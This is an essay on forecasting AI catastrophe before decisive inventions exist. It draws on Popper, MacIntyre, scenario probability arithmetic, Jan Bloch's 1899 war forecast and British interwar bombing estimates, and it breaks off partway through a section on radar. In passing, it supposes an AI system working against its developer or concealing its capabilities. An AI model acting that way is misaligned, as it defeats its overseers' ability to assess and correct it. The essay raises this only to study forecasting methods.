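# Forecasting AI catastrophe when the decisive inventions do not yet exist

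## The problem of forecasting before the decisive invention exists

In AI safety, a threat model describes how a harm could come about, including who or what would cause it, the steps involved, and what would stop it. One might describe a criminal group using an AI system to break into hospital networks, or an AI system working against its own developer. Companies use threat models to choose which dangers to test for before they release an AI system, and legislators use them to decide what to require of those companies. Anyone who writes a threat model is making a forecast, and can base it only on the technology and institutions that exist at the time.

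Forecasters of war and political upheaval have long faced the same problem, because the outcome often depended on an invention, discovery or institutional change that came after they wrote. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a fission bomb. A 1937 study of the next great war could not have drawn on their result. Forecasters have also failed to foresee institutional collapses that involved no new technology, in which an organisation or state rapidly lost its ability to command obedience or do its work.

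AI complicates forecasting further because AI systems may themselves make the decisive inventions. They already do part of the work of scientific research, and many threat models concern superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including invention and strategy. Such a system could invent the decisive weapon or safeguard, and might need far less time than human laboratories did. Forecasters cannot wait until the invention exists, because a safeguard that arrives after the harm is of little use. So they write threat models now, knowing that something important is probably missing. How much the omission weakens a forecast depends a good deal on how the forecast is built.

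### Three kinds of forecast

An extrapolation from current capabilities uses measured rates or trends to project what AI systems will be able to do. A forecaster might record the length of software tasks that AI agents can finish unaided, fit a growth rate to several years of results, and estimate the year in which agents should manage a month-long project. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, finds real predictive signal in some of these inputs, such as trends in computing power. Others can check every step of the method, but it assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it.

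A detailed scenario presents a forecast as a dated sequence of particular events, technologies and decisions. A prominent example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025 and which describes a race to build superintelligence.

A structural argument uses incentives, constraints or relative strength to predict a kind of outcome, without specifying which technology will bring it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make such an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), claiming that a superintelligence would defeat humanity by means nobody can name beforehand.

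Most published forecasts mix the three. For example, the dates in a scenario may come from a measured trend while its ending comes from an argument about incentives, and a new invention could invalidate the dates without affecting that argument. A more detailed forecast gives planners more to act on, but it also contains more claims that an unforeseen invention could make false.

### Popper's argument and the wheel

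Some philosophers have held that the difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of data. The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1957), in *The Poverty of Historicism*, attacked what he called historicism, the belief that laws or patterns of history allow a scientific forecast of its course. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism was one of his main targets. He condensed the case into five statements:

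1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody, therefore, can predict the future course of history.
4. There can accordingly be no theoretical history, no social science that does for history what theoretical physics does for nature.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible, and it collapses.

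The argument depends almost entirely on the second statement. Popper defended it by arguing that people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow, because it would then already be today's knowledge. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) points out that he found this convincing in itself but conceded that it fell short of a logical proof. He referred readers to a longer, more formal proof. He also allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. That exemption covers much of AI safety, where a typical claim is that a particular harm becomes likely if a model has a certain capability and nobody has put a certain safeguard in place.

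The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold Popper's point as a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then stops, aghast, realizing that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years because he has just invented it. To predict an invention, one has to say what it is, and saying what a radically new concept is amounts to inventing it.

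MacIntyre limited his claim to inventions that are radically new. Jules Verne could foresee flying machines because he already had the concepts of a bird and a machine and needed only to combine them. The wheel argument does not rule out predicting inventions of this kind, which combine old ideas. MacIntyre classed as radically new the theorem that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, which underlies much of computing. He argued that nobody could rationally have predicted the proof or the later technology that depended on it.

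MacIntyre's second argument, from mathematical logic, is weaker. Alonzo Church had shown that no mechanical procedure can sort the provable statements of arithmetic from the rest, and MacIntyre inferred that no program could pick out theorems that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's result rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement. A forecaster could be right about most of a few dozen open problems without contradicting it.

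MacIntyre also described kinds of unpredictability that don't depend on invention. People cannot predict their own decisions before they make them. Opponents in a conflict try to mislead each other, and a side that deceives its enemy well will usually deceive outside observers too, so the losers' behaviour is easier to predict than the winners'. Such deception may matter as much as the unpredictability of inventions in a threat model where a hostile state or an AI system gains by concealing what it can do.

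*Popper and the Course of History*, published by Mises Wire, argues that Popper's argument proves less than he thought. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then by definition nobody has it now, but the definition does not establish that there will be any. Similarly, a teacher can truthfully tell a class that they cannot answer the questions whose answers they do not know, without showing that the exam contains any such questions. The article adds that people can know some things about history without knowing its whole course, and one of those things might be exactly what the Marxist, or the AI forecaster, claims.

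Both objections seem right, and they turn a claim about logic into one about the historical record. Mises Wire would itself bet that things unknown today will influence history, and few people would bet against it. We can learn only from cases how often such things overturned a serious forecast, and which parts they overturned.

### Predicting the function without the design

A common reply to Popper is that we can predict what an invention will do even if we can't predict its design. Mises Wire mentions in passing that people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. People can often describe what a device will do in existing terms, even when building it will require concepts nobody has yet. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs destroying cities in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), more than two decades before fission was discovered.

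The reply is strongest when there is independent reason to think the function can be achieved. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. Human brains show that matter can be arranged to do science and strategy, which is one reason people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI accept that machines could in principle do both. Heavy and sustained investment in reaching a function is weaker evidence, since alchemists spent centuries trying to make gold without success.

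The reply does not include a date. People had imagined human flight since the myth of Icarus, long before anyone could build an aircraft. Even for a function as familiar as human work, forecasts can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Surveys of this kind age quickly, but both dates came from the same survey, so the passage of time cannot explain the 69-year gap.

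Predicting what an invention will do also doesn't tell us who will have it first or how others will respond. Wells was right that one bomb could ruin a city, but his bombs went on exploding for days and his airmen dropped them by hand, so someone planning defences from his description would have prepared for the wrong weapon. The offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack with the available technology compared with defending against it, depends on details like these. We can safely predict that AI systems will get better at both finding and repairing flaws in software, but those predictions don't tell us whether computer networks will end up safer. Some functions will be missing from any list of predictions because nobody has yet thought of wanting them.

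### The arithmetic of scenarios

A detailed scenario becomes less likely with each uncertain step it requires. Suppose a story about an AI catastrophe needs ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening regardless of whether the others happen. Each step is likely on its own, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11 percent.

Showing that one story is improbable does not show that the catastrophe is improbable, because other routes may lead to it. Suppose there are four other routes, each with the same 0.107 probability as the original story, and all five are independent. The probability that all five fail is (1 − 0.107)⁵ ≈ 0.567, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 43 percent. If events rule out the original story, the chance falls to about 37 percent. Someone who had believed the outcome likely because of that story should then become slightly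 less confident, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the danger has passed.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, and most arguments over AI scenarios eventually become arguments about that assumption. If the five routes share their first three steps, the combined chance drops from 43 to about 35 percent, and a failure at any shared step rules out all five. One shared step might be developers building a system capable enough to be dangerous. Within a single route, assuming independence can make the estimate too low, because steps often make each other likelier. A company that has already ignored two warnings, for example, will probably ignore a third. If each of the ten steps has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a chance of about 60 percent. A sceptic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into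 enough steps and forgetting that the later odds depend on the earlier ones.

A forecaster has to defend the estimated number of routes to catastrophe as carefully as the probability of each. Unlisted routes add to the total risk, which supports structural arguments, but a forecaster cannot simply assert that dozens exist. An unforeseen invention may close routes as well as open them. Forecasters also have to multiply the probabilities of successive steps when they assess reassuring stories. A plan that relies on regulation, for example, works only if regulators notice the danger, agree on a remedy, pass a law and enforce it in time.

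Readers tend to judge a detailed scenario more probable than a simpler one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, outspoken and concerned with social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

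In another experiment, closer to the present subject, they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, and they rated the two events together more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, although the combination had to be less likely.

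A scenario's vividness is no evidence for it, but scenarios can still be useful. A scenario with dates commits its writer to claims that others can check, and it can reveal a dependency that is easy to miss in a general argument. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, preparing for those that are plausible, serious and hard to meet, without first agreeing on their probability. This approach is sensible, but its value against an invention nobody has listed depends on whether preparations for one contingency also help with others.

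### Four questions for comparing forecasts

The same three questions apply to a war forecast from 1899 and an AI threat model from 2025. The first is which premises the conclusion depended on. The second is what the forecast missed. MacIntyre's distinction helps here, because a forecaster has a better excuse for missing an invention that nobody could have conceived than for missing one that combined ideas already in circulation. The third is which parts of the forecast held up, and whether they did so because they were right or because they were too vague for almost anything to contradict them.

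Thomas Malthus, whom McDonough uses to illustrate Popper's argument, is a convenient test case. From 1798 onwards, Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food supply grows by at most a fixed amount in the same period. Over two centuries, population would grow 256-fold and food only ninefold. His conclusion depended on the premise about food, which was definite and proved false. His argument left out, among other things, synthetic fertiliser, better crops and modern contraception, and only the fertiliser clearly needed science that he lacked. His claim that no population can outgrow its food supply indefinitely is true, but it has survived largely because it gives neither a date nor a limit.

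When judging a forecast of disaster, we should also allow for the possibility that people read it and acted to prevent the disaster. McDonough observes that capitalists could learn from Marx's own books where their system was weak, and repair it. A warning that fails for this reason has served its purpose, but anyone whose forecast fails can claim this, so the claim should count only where there is evidence that somebody changed course because of the warning.

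## Jan Bloch's 1899 forecast of industrial war

Jan Bloch (1836–1902) was a Warsaw banker from a poor Jewish family who made his fortune building railways in the Russian Empire. In the 1890s he tried to predict what the next war between Europe's great powers would be like. Pieczewski (2016), in *John Bloch's The Future of War*, traces the project to a request Bloch made on behalf of Warsaw's merchants to see the plans for protecting the city in wartime. The documents covered only military matters and left out food, medical care and evacuation, although Russian strategists expected to fight the main battles on Polish soil.

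Bloch did not claim to be a military authority. He read the technical literature and questioned officers from several armies. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, he also paid for firing trials on army ranges and compiled statistics on the cost of war. His six-volume study concerned a war of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia. He set aside colonial campaigns and wars between small states in a long interview with the journalist W. T. Stead, which opens the English abridgement, *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899).

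### From the rifle to famine

Bloch began with the infantry rifle. The new magazine rifles let a soldier fire about twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and the bullet flew so flat that it could hit anyone in its path for 660 yards. Smokeless powder hid the man who fired and removed the smoke that had once covered an advance. Artillery had improved even more. Using a Prussian general's figures, Bloch calculated what would happen to 10,000 men advancing 2,200 yards in loose order against a fortified position. The defenders' guns would scatter 275,000 bullets and fragments, of which 10,330 would hit a man, more than one for each attacker.

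Bloch expected soldiers to respond by digging trenches. A man firing from a trench exposes only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height. Bloch cited the Russian general Skugarevski's estimate that if 400 men attacked 100 entrenched defenders from 225 paces, only 74 would be left to use their bayonets. A fourfold advantage was not enough, and French calculations put the necessary ratio at eight to one. Neither alliance could hope for that, since each could mobilise a little over five million men. Bloch predicted that the armies would be separated by a strip of ground that nobody could cross alive.

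The rest of the argument was economic. Bloch cited the elder Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian field marshal who had beaten France in 1870, for the view that such a war would last at least two years. Keeping ten million soldiers in the field would cost the five powers £4 million a day, or £1.46 billion a year, more than Bloch's total for all European wars from Waterloo to 1878. Mobilisation would take men from the farms and trains from the food trade just as the war cut off imports. If Germany had relied on its own wheat in 1895, it would have been without bread for 102 days of the year. Prices would soar, the industrial towns would go hungry, and socialists would lead the hungry into revolution. Bloch expected the war to end in "the bankruptcy of nations and the break-up of the whole social organisation".

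### The forecast against the war

By the end of 1914 two lines of trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea, and for more than three years neither side moved them far. Bloch had correctly predicted the entrenchment, the deadlock and the minor role of the bayonet. The war lasted 51 months, and the belligerents mobilised more than 60 million men, far more than the ten million soldiers he had estimated.

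Bloch's account of why attacks would fail was less accurate. Artillery did most of the killing, much of it by indirect fire, from guns whose crews could not see their targets. History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* points out that he did not foresee this. He expected rifles to shrink to a calibre of 3 millimetres, so that a soldier could carry 575 cartridges, but the armies of 1914 used calibres between 6.5 and 8. Attackers could cross the ground between the trenches. The historian Bret Devereaux explains in ACOUP's *Collections* (2021) that they could often take the enemy's front line behind a heavy bombardment, but then had to bring up men and guns over ground their own shells had wrecked, while the defenders' reserves arrived by rail. In the east, where fewer men held a much longer front, the deadlock was weaker, and in 1915 the Germans drove the Russians out of Poland.

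Some steps in Bloch's argument were wrong. He thought so many officers would die in the first weeks that armies would turn into mobs. Officers did die at a higher rate than their men, but armies trained and promoted replacements. When Stead suggested that armies might run out of ammunition, Bloch replied that "of powder and shot there is always plenty", yet by 1915 every major army was short of shells. Germany also lost the Chilean nitrates from which it made explosives. It kept fighting partly because Fritz Haber had shown in 1909, ten years after Bloch's book appeared in English, how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Without that discovery the war might well have been shorter.

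Bloch was broadly right about hunger, but he misjudged who would suffer first. The British blockade and the loss of farm labour caused severe food shortages in Germany from 1916. Bloch had thought Russia the safest of the powers because it exported four million tons of grain a year. But the railways could not supply the capital with grain from the provinces. Bread shortages in Petrograd helped start the revolution that forced out Tsar Nicholas II in March 1917, and the Bolsheviks seized power that November. Bloch had warned that getting food to the industrial centres in wartime would be hard even in Russia, but he still thought Russians were more likely to suffer from a glut than from a shortage.

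Three more empires followed. The Ottoman Empire signed an armistice on 30 October 1918, having lost most of its Arab lands, and Turkish nationalists abolished the sultanate in 1922. Austria-Hungary broke up in late October and early November 1918 as its peoples declared their own states. Revolution in Germany ended Wilhelm II's rule on 9 November. Unlike the Soviet collapse of 1991, which came in peacetime, these collapses followed pressures that Bloch had described. But he had also said that society would break up even in a victorious power. Of the five powers in his calculation, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary lost their regimes during the war, while the French and Italian regimes survived it, although mutinies spread through much of the French army in 1917. Defeat on the battlefield explains much of the difference.

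### What Bloch got wrong or left out

Bloch told Stead, "There will be no war in the future," but when pressed, he explained that governments could still start a great war, though none could win one without ruining itself. This qualification keeps his claim from being plainly wrong, but also makes it hard to refute. The prospect of ruin would make war impossible only if statesmen accepted his calculation and acted on it.

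Few soldiers accepted Bloch's forecast. History Today records the replies when he presented it at the Royal United Service Institution in London in 1901. A cavalry colonel complained that he had "simply wiped the floor with us cavalry". The chairman, Major General Maurice, thought artillery could still do its job by shutting defenders up "like rats in a hole". Both sides then found new evidence in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. A British artillery captain noted that Japan's attacks had always succeeded. The strategist Basil Liddell Hart later cited the war's trenches, barbed wire and machine guns as proof that Bloch had been right.

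Bloch's largest mistake was in finance, his own profession. He expected the outbreak of war to cut the price of securities by a quarter to a half, making it hard for governments to borrow. He thought they would then resort to forced loans and paper money, which would work only for a short time. Stead objected that bankrupt nations had often fought wars, but Bloch dismissed the precedents. By 1917 Britain alone was spending about £7 million a day, and its national debt rose from about £650 million in 1914 to more than £7 billion in 1919. Governments sold bonds to their citizens, printed money, rationed food and directed industry, and Britain and France also borrowed in New York. Pieczewski credits Bloch with foreseeing the debts, the inflation, the end of the gold standard and Europe's loss of economic leadership to America. These did happen, but they resulted mostly from keeping the war going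 and did not stop it.

The weapons he missed mattered less. The abridgement mentions poisonous fumes from bursting shells, but not gas as a weapon. Yet in 1899 delegates at the Hague peace conference, which Bloch attended as an observer, agreed to ban shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. H. G. Wells described armoured fighting vehicles in a story of 1903. By MacIntyre's test, gas weapons and armoured vehicles were both foreseeable combinations of existing ideas. The abridgement mentions balloons for observing the enemy, while 1914-1918-online says that Bloch counted bombers among the decisive weapons. None of these inventions broke the deadlock. The Germans opened a gap with chlorine near Ypres in April 1915 but could not exploit it. Britain sent 49 tanks into battle on the Somme on 15 September 1916, and only three still worked the next day.

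### The German plan for a six-week victory

The German general staff also recognised that a long war would be ruinous, and concluded that it had to win quickly. Its chief until the start of 1906, Alfred von Schlieffen, proposed in a memorandum that most of the army march through neutral Belgium, around the French frontier forts, and destroy the French armies in about six weeks. The troops would then go east by rail before Russia was ready. Historians dispute how far the memorandum was a working plan, but the younger Helmuth von Moltke, the field marshal's nephew, followed its outline in August 1914.

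The German plan required Russia to mobilize slowly, Belgium to yield or resist only weakly, and the French army to fail to regroup in time. Two Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August, and Moltke sent two corps east from his attacking wing. Belgium fought, and the invasion brought Britain into the war. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, moved troops to Paris by rail while the German infantry advanced on foot, far ahead of its supplies. In the second week of September, the French and British drove the Germans back from the Marne. Devereaux, writing on ACOUP, calls the plan unworkable from the start, though he also blames Moltke for panicking. A forecast of quick victory depended on all of these assumptions, while Bloch's forecast required only that something stop the attacker.

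The Germans were right about how long fortresses would last, which Bloch overestimated. He calculated that a well-defended modern fortress would hold out for at least 120 days, but German heavy howitzers helped take the last of the Liège forts on 16 August, twelve days after the invasion began.

Bloch's own campaign scenarios did no better than Schlieffen's. *Is War Now Impossible?* gives Germany only two ways of invading France directly, storming the frontier forts or forcing the narrow gaps between them. Bloch judged it more likely that Germany would stand on the defensive in the west and attack Russia first, the reverse of what happened. He also calculated that if the Germans reached Paris, they would have 520,000 men for the siege against 1,160,000 French. Events made these details useless, but his general claim that an invading army weakens with every mile it advances held up well on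 the Marne.

### What ended the stalemate in 1918

New ways of using existing weapons may have broken the deadlock, if new weapons did not. On 21 March 1918 the German army launched Operation Michael against the British and advanced up to 40 miles in two weeks, with very few tanks. A short, violent bombardment stunned the defenders without wrecking the ground as thoroughly as earlier ones had. Small groups of infantry then slipped past the strongpoints and left them for the troops behind to attack.

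The political scientist Stephen Biddle built a general theory on such methods in *Military Power* (2004). According to Princeton University Press's summary, he argues that battles depend less on numbers and equipment than on "force employment", the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses them. Since about 1900, firepower has been lethal enough to destroy troops who advance in masses in the open. An army can survive it by using cover, dispersing, suppressing enemy fire, letting small units move independently and holding reserves in depth behind them. Biddle calls this combination the modern system.

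Michael is one of his three historical tests. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, observes that these cases seem to favour rival explanations based on numbers or technology, so his success in explaining them is stronger evidence for his theory. The lasting influence of these methods also supports him. 1914-1918-online's *Military Developments of World War I* treats nearly all later military advances as incremental improvements to the system that emerged by 1918. On this view, Bloch wrongly assumed that the power of weapons determined what soldiers could do.

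Devereaux's article replies that French staff officers were publishing the basic principles of infiltration as early as April 1915, and that German counterattacks took back the ground these attacks won. Operation Michael pushed a large bulge into the Allied line, but the Germans never reached open country, and the bulge was harder to defend than the line they had left. Devereaux writes that "in the race between leg infantry and trains, the trains always won." Paier, in *The German Offensives, 1918*, puts more of the blame on the broken terrain and on German leadership, which had no operational goal once the first attack had succeeded. 1914-1918-online's *On the Road to Modern War* notes that combustion engines were still too weak to restore mobility, and the Renault FT, perhaps the best tank of the war, reached only 4.3 miles an hour.

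Devereaux's own answer is attrition. The blockade had left Germany short of food and steel, and American troops were arriving in numbers Germany could not match. The front moved less than 100 miles even in the Allies' victorious last hundred days, and each side lost about a million men.

That explanation of why Germany could not go on seems right, but it understates the role of the fighting. Allied troops broke into the Hindenburg Line, Germany's strongest defensive position in the west, at the end of September 1918, and the German high command called for an armistice on the 29th. Biddle's methods help explain why an exhausted army lost ground week after week when it might have held its trenches through another winter. Their success in 1918 does not show that the same attacks would have beaten the German army of 1916.

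### How far the argument was structural

Bloch first extrapolated from current capabilities, predicting a stalemate from the rifles, guns and powder of the 1890s. The second half of his case was a structural argument that if neither side could win quickly, millions of soldiers would still have to eat while fewer people grew food. This argument hardly depended on which weapons caused the stalemate, so he could be right about hunger and revolution even though he was wrong about rifle calibres and did not mention tanks.

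The stalemate depended on the balance between firepower and mobility: armies had no means of carrying men through enemy fire, and defenders could bring up reserves faster than attackers could. Gas and the early tanks did not change this balance, but it had changed by 1940, when Germany's Panzer II could travel at over 24 miles an hour for about 100 miles and tanks could carry radios. That year Germany defeated France in six weeks, astonishing Allied leaders who had expected something closer to the trench warfare of the previous war. Bloch had expected further progress in weapons to make attack even harder, so he gave no hint of what kind of invention would make his conclusion obsolete. His economic argument held up longer. The war that Germany began in 1939 went on for nearly six years, and a coalition with far greater resources won it.

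## British forecasts of air bombardment, 1924 to 1941

Bloch had expected new weapons to favour the defender, but after the First World War many military writers thought the aeroplane would favour the attacker, so strongly that armies might hardly matter. The best known was Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who published *The Command of the Air* in 1921. He argued that because aircraft can approach from any direction, a defender has to guard everything at once, while the attacker can send its whole force against one place. He thought the only real protection was to destroy the enemy's air force before it took off. The side that did so could then drop explosives, incendiaries and poison gas on the other's cities until the inhabitants made their government ask for peace. His theory held only if defenders could not stop bombers and civilians would not endure bombing.

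British airmen reached much the same view largely on their own. Hugh Trenchard, who headed the Royal Air Force (RAF) in the 1920s, compared bombing to a football match, which a side cannot win by defending its goal. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving as a senior minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, Alexander's history of British fighter defence, calls this disingenuous. Baldwin was trying to advance disarmament talks in Geneva, and in the RAF's 1931 exercises fighters had intercepted 83 percent of the day raids on London and 46 percent of the night raids. These results don't refute Baldwin, because the exercises didn't show how many bombers would have been shot down, but they suggest that "some bombers will always get through" would have been closer to what the RAF knew.

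### How a small sample became a planning rule

Ministries could not work out from Douhet or Baldwin how many hospital beds to prepare. In *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of his official history of wartime social policy, Richard Titmuss (1950) traces the origin of the casualty estimates used for planning. During the First World War, German raiders dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and killed or injured 4,820 people, or 16 per ton. In London, there were 52 casualties per ton in sixteen night raids and 121 per ton in two day raids. In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's central planning body, thought it "fair to assume" 50 casualties per ton in densely populated areas, a third of them fatal.

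The London sample was poor as well as small. In the next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss shows that the figure of 52 casualties per ton came from dividing 1,088 casualties by an estimated 21 tons. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of those casualties, and a crush at a shelter another 28. The official history of the air war put the tonnage at about 24.5. Excluding those 158 casualties and using the higher tonnage lowers the ratio to 930 ÷ 24.5, or about 38 per ton. A single hit on a printing works in Long Acre caused 123 casualties, which raised the ratio considerably. The Air Staff also applied the same ratio to every ton, although deaths, injuries and flight would reduce the population after the first few days.

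By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton had come from, but they kept multiplying by it as the Air Staff raised its estimate of the tonnage that might fall. The official expectation for London was 75 tons a day in 1922, 150 by 1934 and 644 in 1937. To reach 644, the Air Staff assumed that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry a total of 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, and then more for weather, accidents and British defences. It also allowed for as much as 3,500 tons in the first twenty-four hours. In March 1939 the Air Ministry told the Ministry of Health to expect an average of 700 tons a day for the first fortnight.

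The Home Office took a second sample from the Spanish Civil War. According to reports from Barcelona, 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in March 1938, and the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department adopted a ratio of 72 casualties per ton. It assumed that 24 would die, 24 would be seriously injured and 24 slightly injured, although the reports did not divide the injured this way. About six months after it began using these figures, the Home Office received the totals for almost the whole war. Some 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona, causing 17.2 casualties per ton, which turned out to be very close to the rate in British cities in 1940 and 1941. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether anyone passed these totals on to the other ministries, or how much influence they had.

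### The expected panic

Officials feared a collapse of morale at least as much as the bombs. In 1924 the first committee on air raid precautions predicted that the moral effect of bombing would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. Winston Churchill told the Commons in 1934 that continuous attack would drive three or four million Londoners into the open country. London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 regular troops to control the expected exodus. In October 1938 eighteen specialists in mental health sent the Ministry of Health a report suggesting that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Applied to the government's casualty estimates, that ratio meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neuroses in the first six months.

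Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found little basis for this fear beyond instinctive opinion. Planners cited the winter of 1917–18, when as many as 300,000 people had sheltered in London's underground stations in one night. That looks more like prudence than panic, particularly in a city with almost no other shelters. Better evidence came in May 1939, when Emilio Mira, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona, told the ministry that the Spanish civil war had brought no marked increase in acute psychoses or neuroses.

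Nothing like the predicted breakdown happened. Titmuss reports in a later chapter, *Argument of Strain*, that hospitals and clinics saw fewer neurotic patients during the raids, that suicides fell and that drunkenness dropped by more than half. Even at the peak, only about one Londoner in seven spent the night in a tube station or public shelter. In November 1940 six in ten slept in their own homes. Thousands of people in Plymouth, Hull and Merseyside walked out to the countryside every evening. This alarmed the government, but those whose houses had not been seriously damaged by bombs missed no more work than people who stayed. Greater London lost a larger share of its population around the outbreak of war, before any bombs had fallen, than during the nine months of heavy raids.

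Historians have since questioned whether hospital figures could capture civilian distress. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, a re-examination of the medical evidence, finds little sign that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but leaves open whether more people suffered from stress-related complaints such as dyspepsia. Croft's doctoral thesis (2016) shows that doctors at the time disagreed about how much neurosis there was, and that politics as well as medicine shaped the official account. These findings count against the claim that people were hardly affected, but they do not support a forecast of millions of acute cases and troops in the stations.

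### Working the numbers

The bleakest forecast came from the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning. In 1937, while estimating the cost of compensating air-raid victims, it assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, 1.8 million casualties would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, which is close to the Air Staff's figure of 644.

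In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compares what was forecast with what happened. The comparison is useful because the tonnage of bombs that fell in 1940 alone almost matched what the 1937 assumption implied.

| | 1937 assumption | 1940 | Whole war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | 34,870 | 70,995 |
| Period | 60 days | One year | 1939–45 |
| Killed | 600,000 | 23,767 | 60,595 |
| All casualties | 1,800,000 | about 108,000 | about 295,000 |
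| Casualties per ton | 50 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The planners overestimated both how fast bombs would fall and how many people each ton would hurt. The weight of bombs they had assumed for sixty days took about a year to fall. About twice that weight fell over the whole war, and it killed only a tenth as many people as they had assumed.

These totals are imperfect and cover slightly different things, but that could not account for a gap of more than half a million deaths. Titmuss's appendix *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* counts mines and incendiaries as well as high explosive, and includes 6,602 tons of flying bombs and rockets, which no planner had in mind in 1937. *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*, an appendix to the official history of Britain's air defence, attributes 8,938 of the deaths to those weapons and 148 to guns firing across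 the Channel. That leaves 51,509 deaths from about 64,400 tons dropped by piloted aircraft, or 0.8 per ton, compared with the nearly 17 per ton implied by the forecast. The death toll includes some people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and excludes servicemen, police and firemen. Titmuss warns in *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* that the injury figures are probably too low, because many people never went to a hospital or first-aid post.

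But the national average of 4.2 casualties per ton is an unfair test of a forecast made for crowded cities, because many bombs fell on suburbs, small towns and fields. In the London region in early 1941, the rate ranged from 2.9 casualties per ton where there were fewer than five people per acre to about 20 where there were more than forty. Titmuss concludes that a ton of high explosive dropped at night on a large city killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, for a total of 15 to 20. The multiplier of 50 was about three times this rate, and the Barcelona figure of 72 was about four times.

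The 1937 forecast overestimated daily tonnage by a similar factor. A British estimate for October 1940, one of the heaviest months, is 6,910 tons for the whole country, or 223 a day, a little over a third of the 600 assumed in 1937. Sixty days at this rate, with every bomb landing on a large city and causing 17.5 casualties per ton, would have caused about 234,000 casualties. Correcting both errors therefore cuts the forecast of 1.8 million to roughly an eighth, and each error inflated the forecast by a little under three times.

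The forecasters' total error is more certain than how much of it came from tonnage and how much from casualties per ton. German records give a higher tonnage for October than the British count, at more than 8,000 tons of high explosive, and Titmuss calculated that German claims for seven big raids would imply 174,000 tons for the whole war. If more bombs fell than the British counted, the forecasters were less wrong about tonnage and more wrong about casualties per ton.

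### Radar and the daylight battle

Trenchard and Baldwin had good reason to doubt that fighters could stop bombers. A fighter squadron needed time to take off and climb, and in the 1920s the RAF had to place its main fighter zone 35 miles inland because the earliest warning came from observers on the coast. The problem grew worse as bombers became faster. The RAF tried to detect engine noise from out at sea with acoustic mirrors, concrete structures up to 200 feet long, but the mirrors had only limited success in the exercises of 1933.

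The answer came from radio. In early 1935 Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, suggested to an Air Ministry committee that an aircraft should reflect enough of a radio beam for a receiver on the ground to detect it. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* describes the trial on 26 February, in which a BBC short-wave transmitter near Daventry sent a continuous beam on a wavelength of 49 metres while a Heyford bomber flew back and forth. Watson-Watt, his assistant Arnold Wilkins and an official from the committee watched an oscilloscope in a van and saw the aircraft's echo at distances of up to eight miles.

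Operational radar used short pulses, which also gave the distance to an aircraft. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after time t comes from a distance of ct/2. A delay of one thousandth of a second means the aircraft is about 150 kilometres (93 miles) away.

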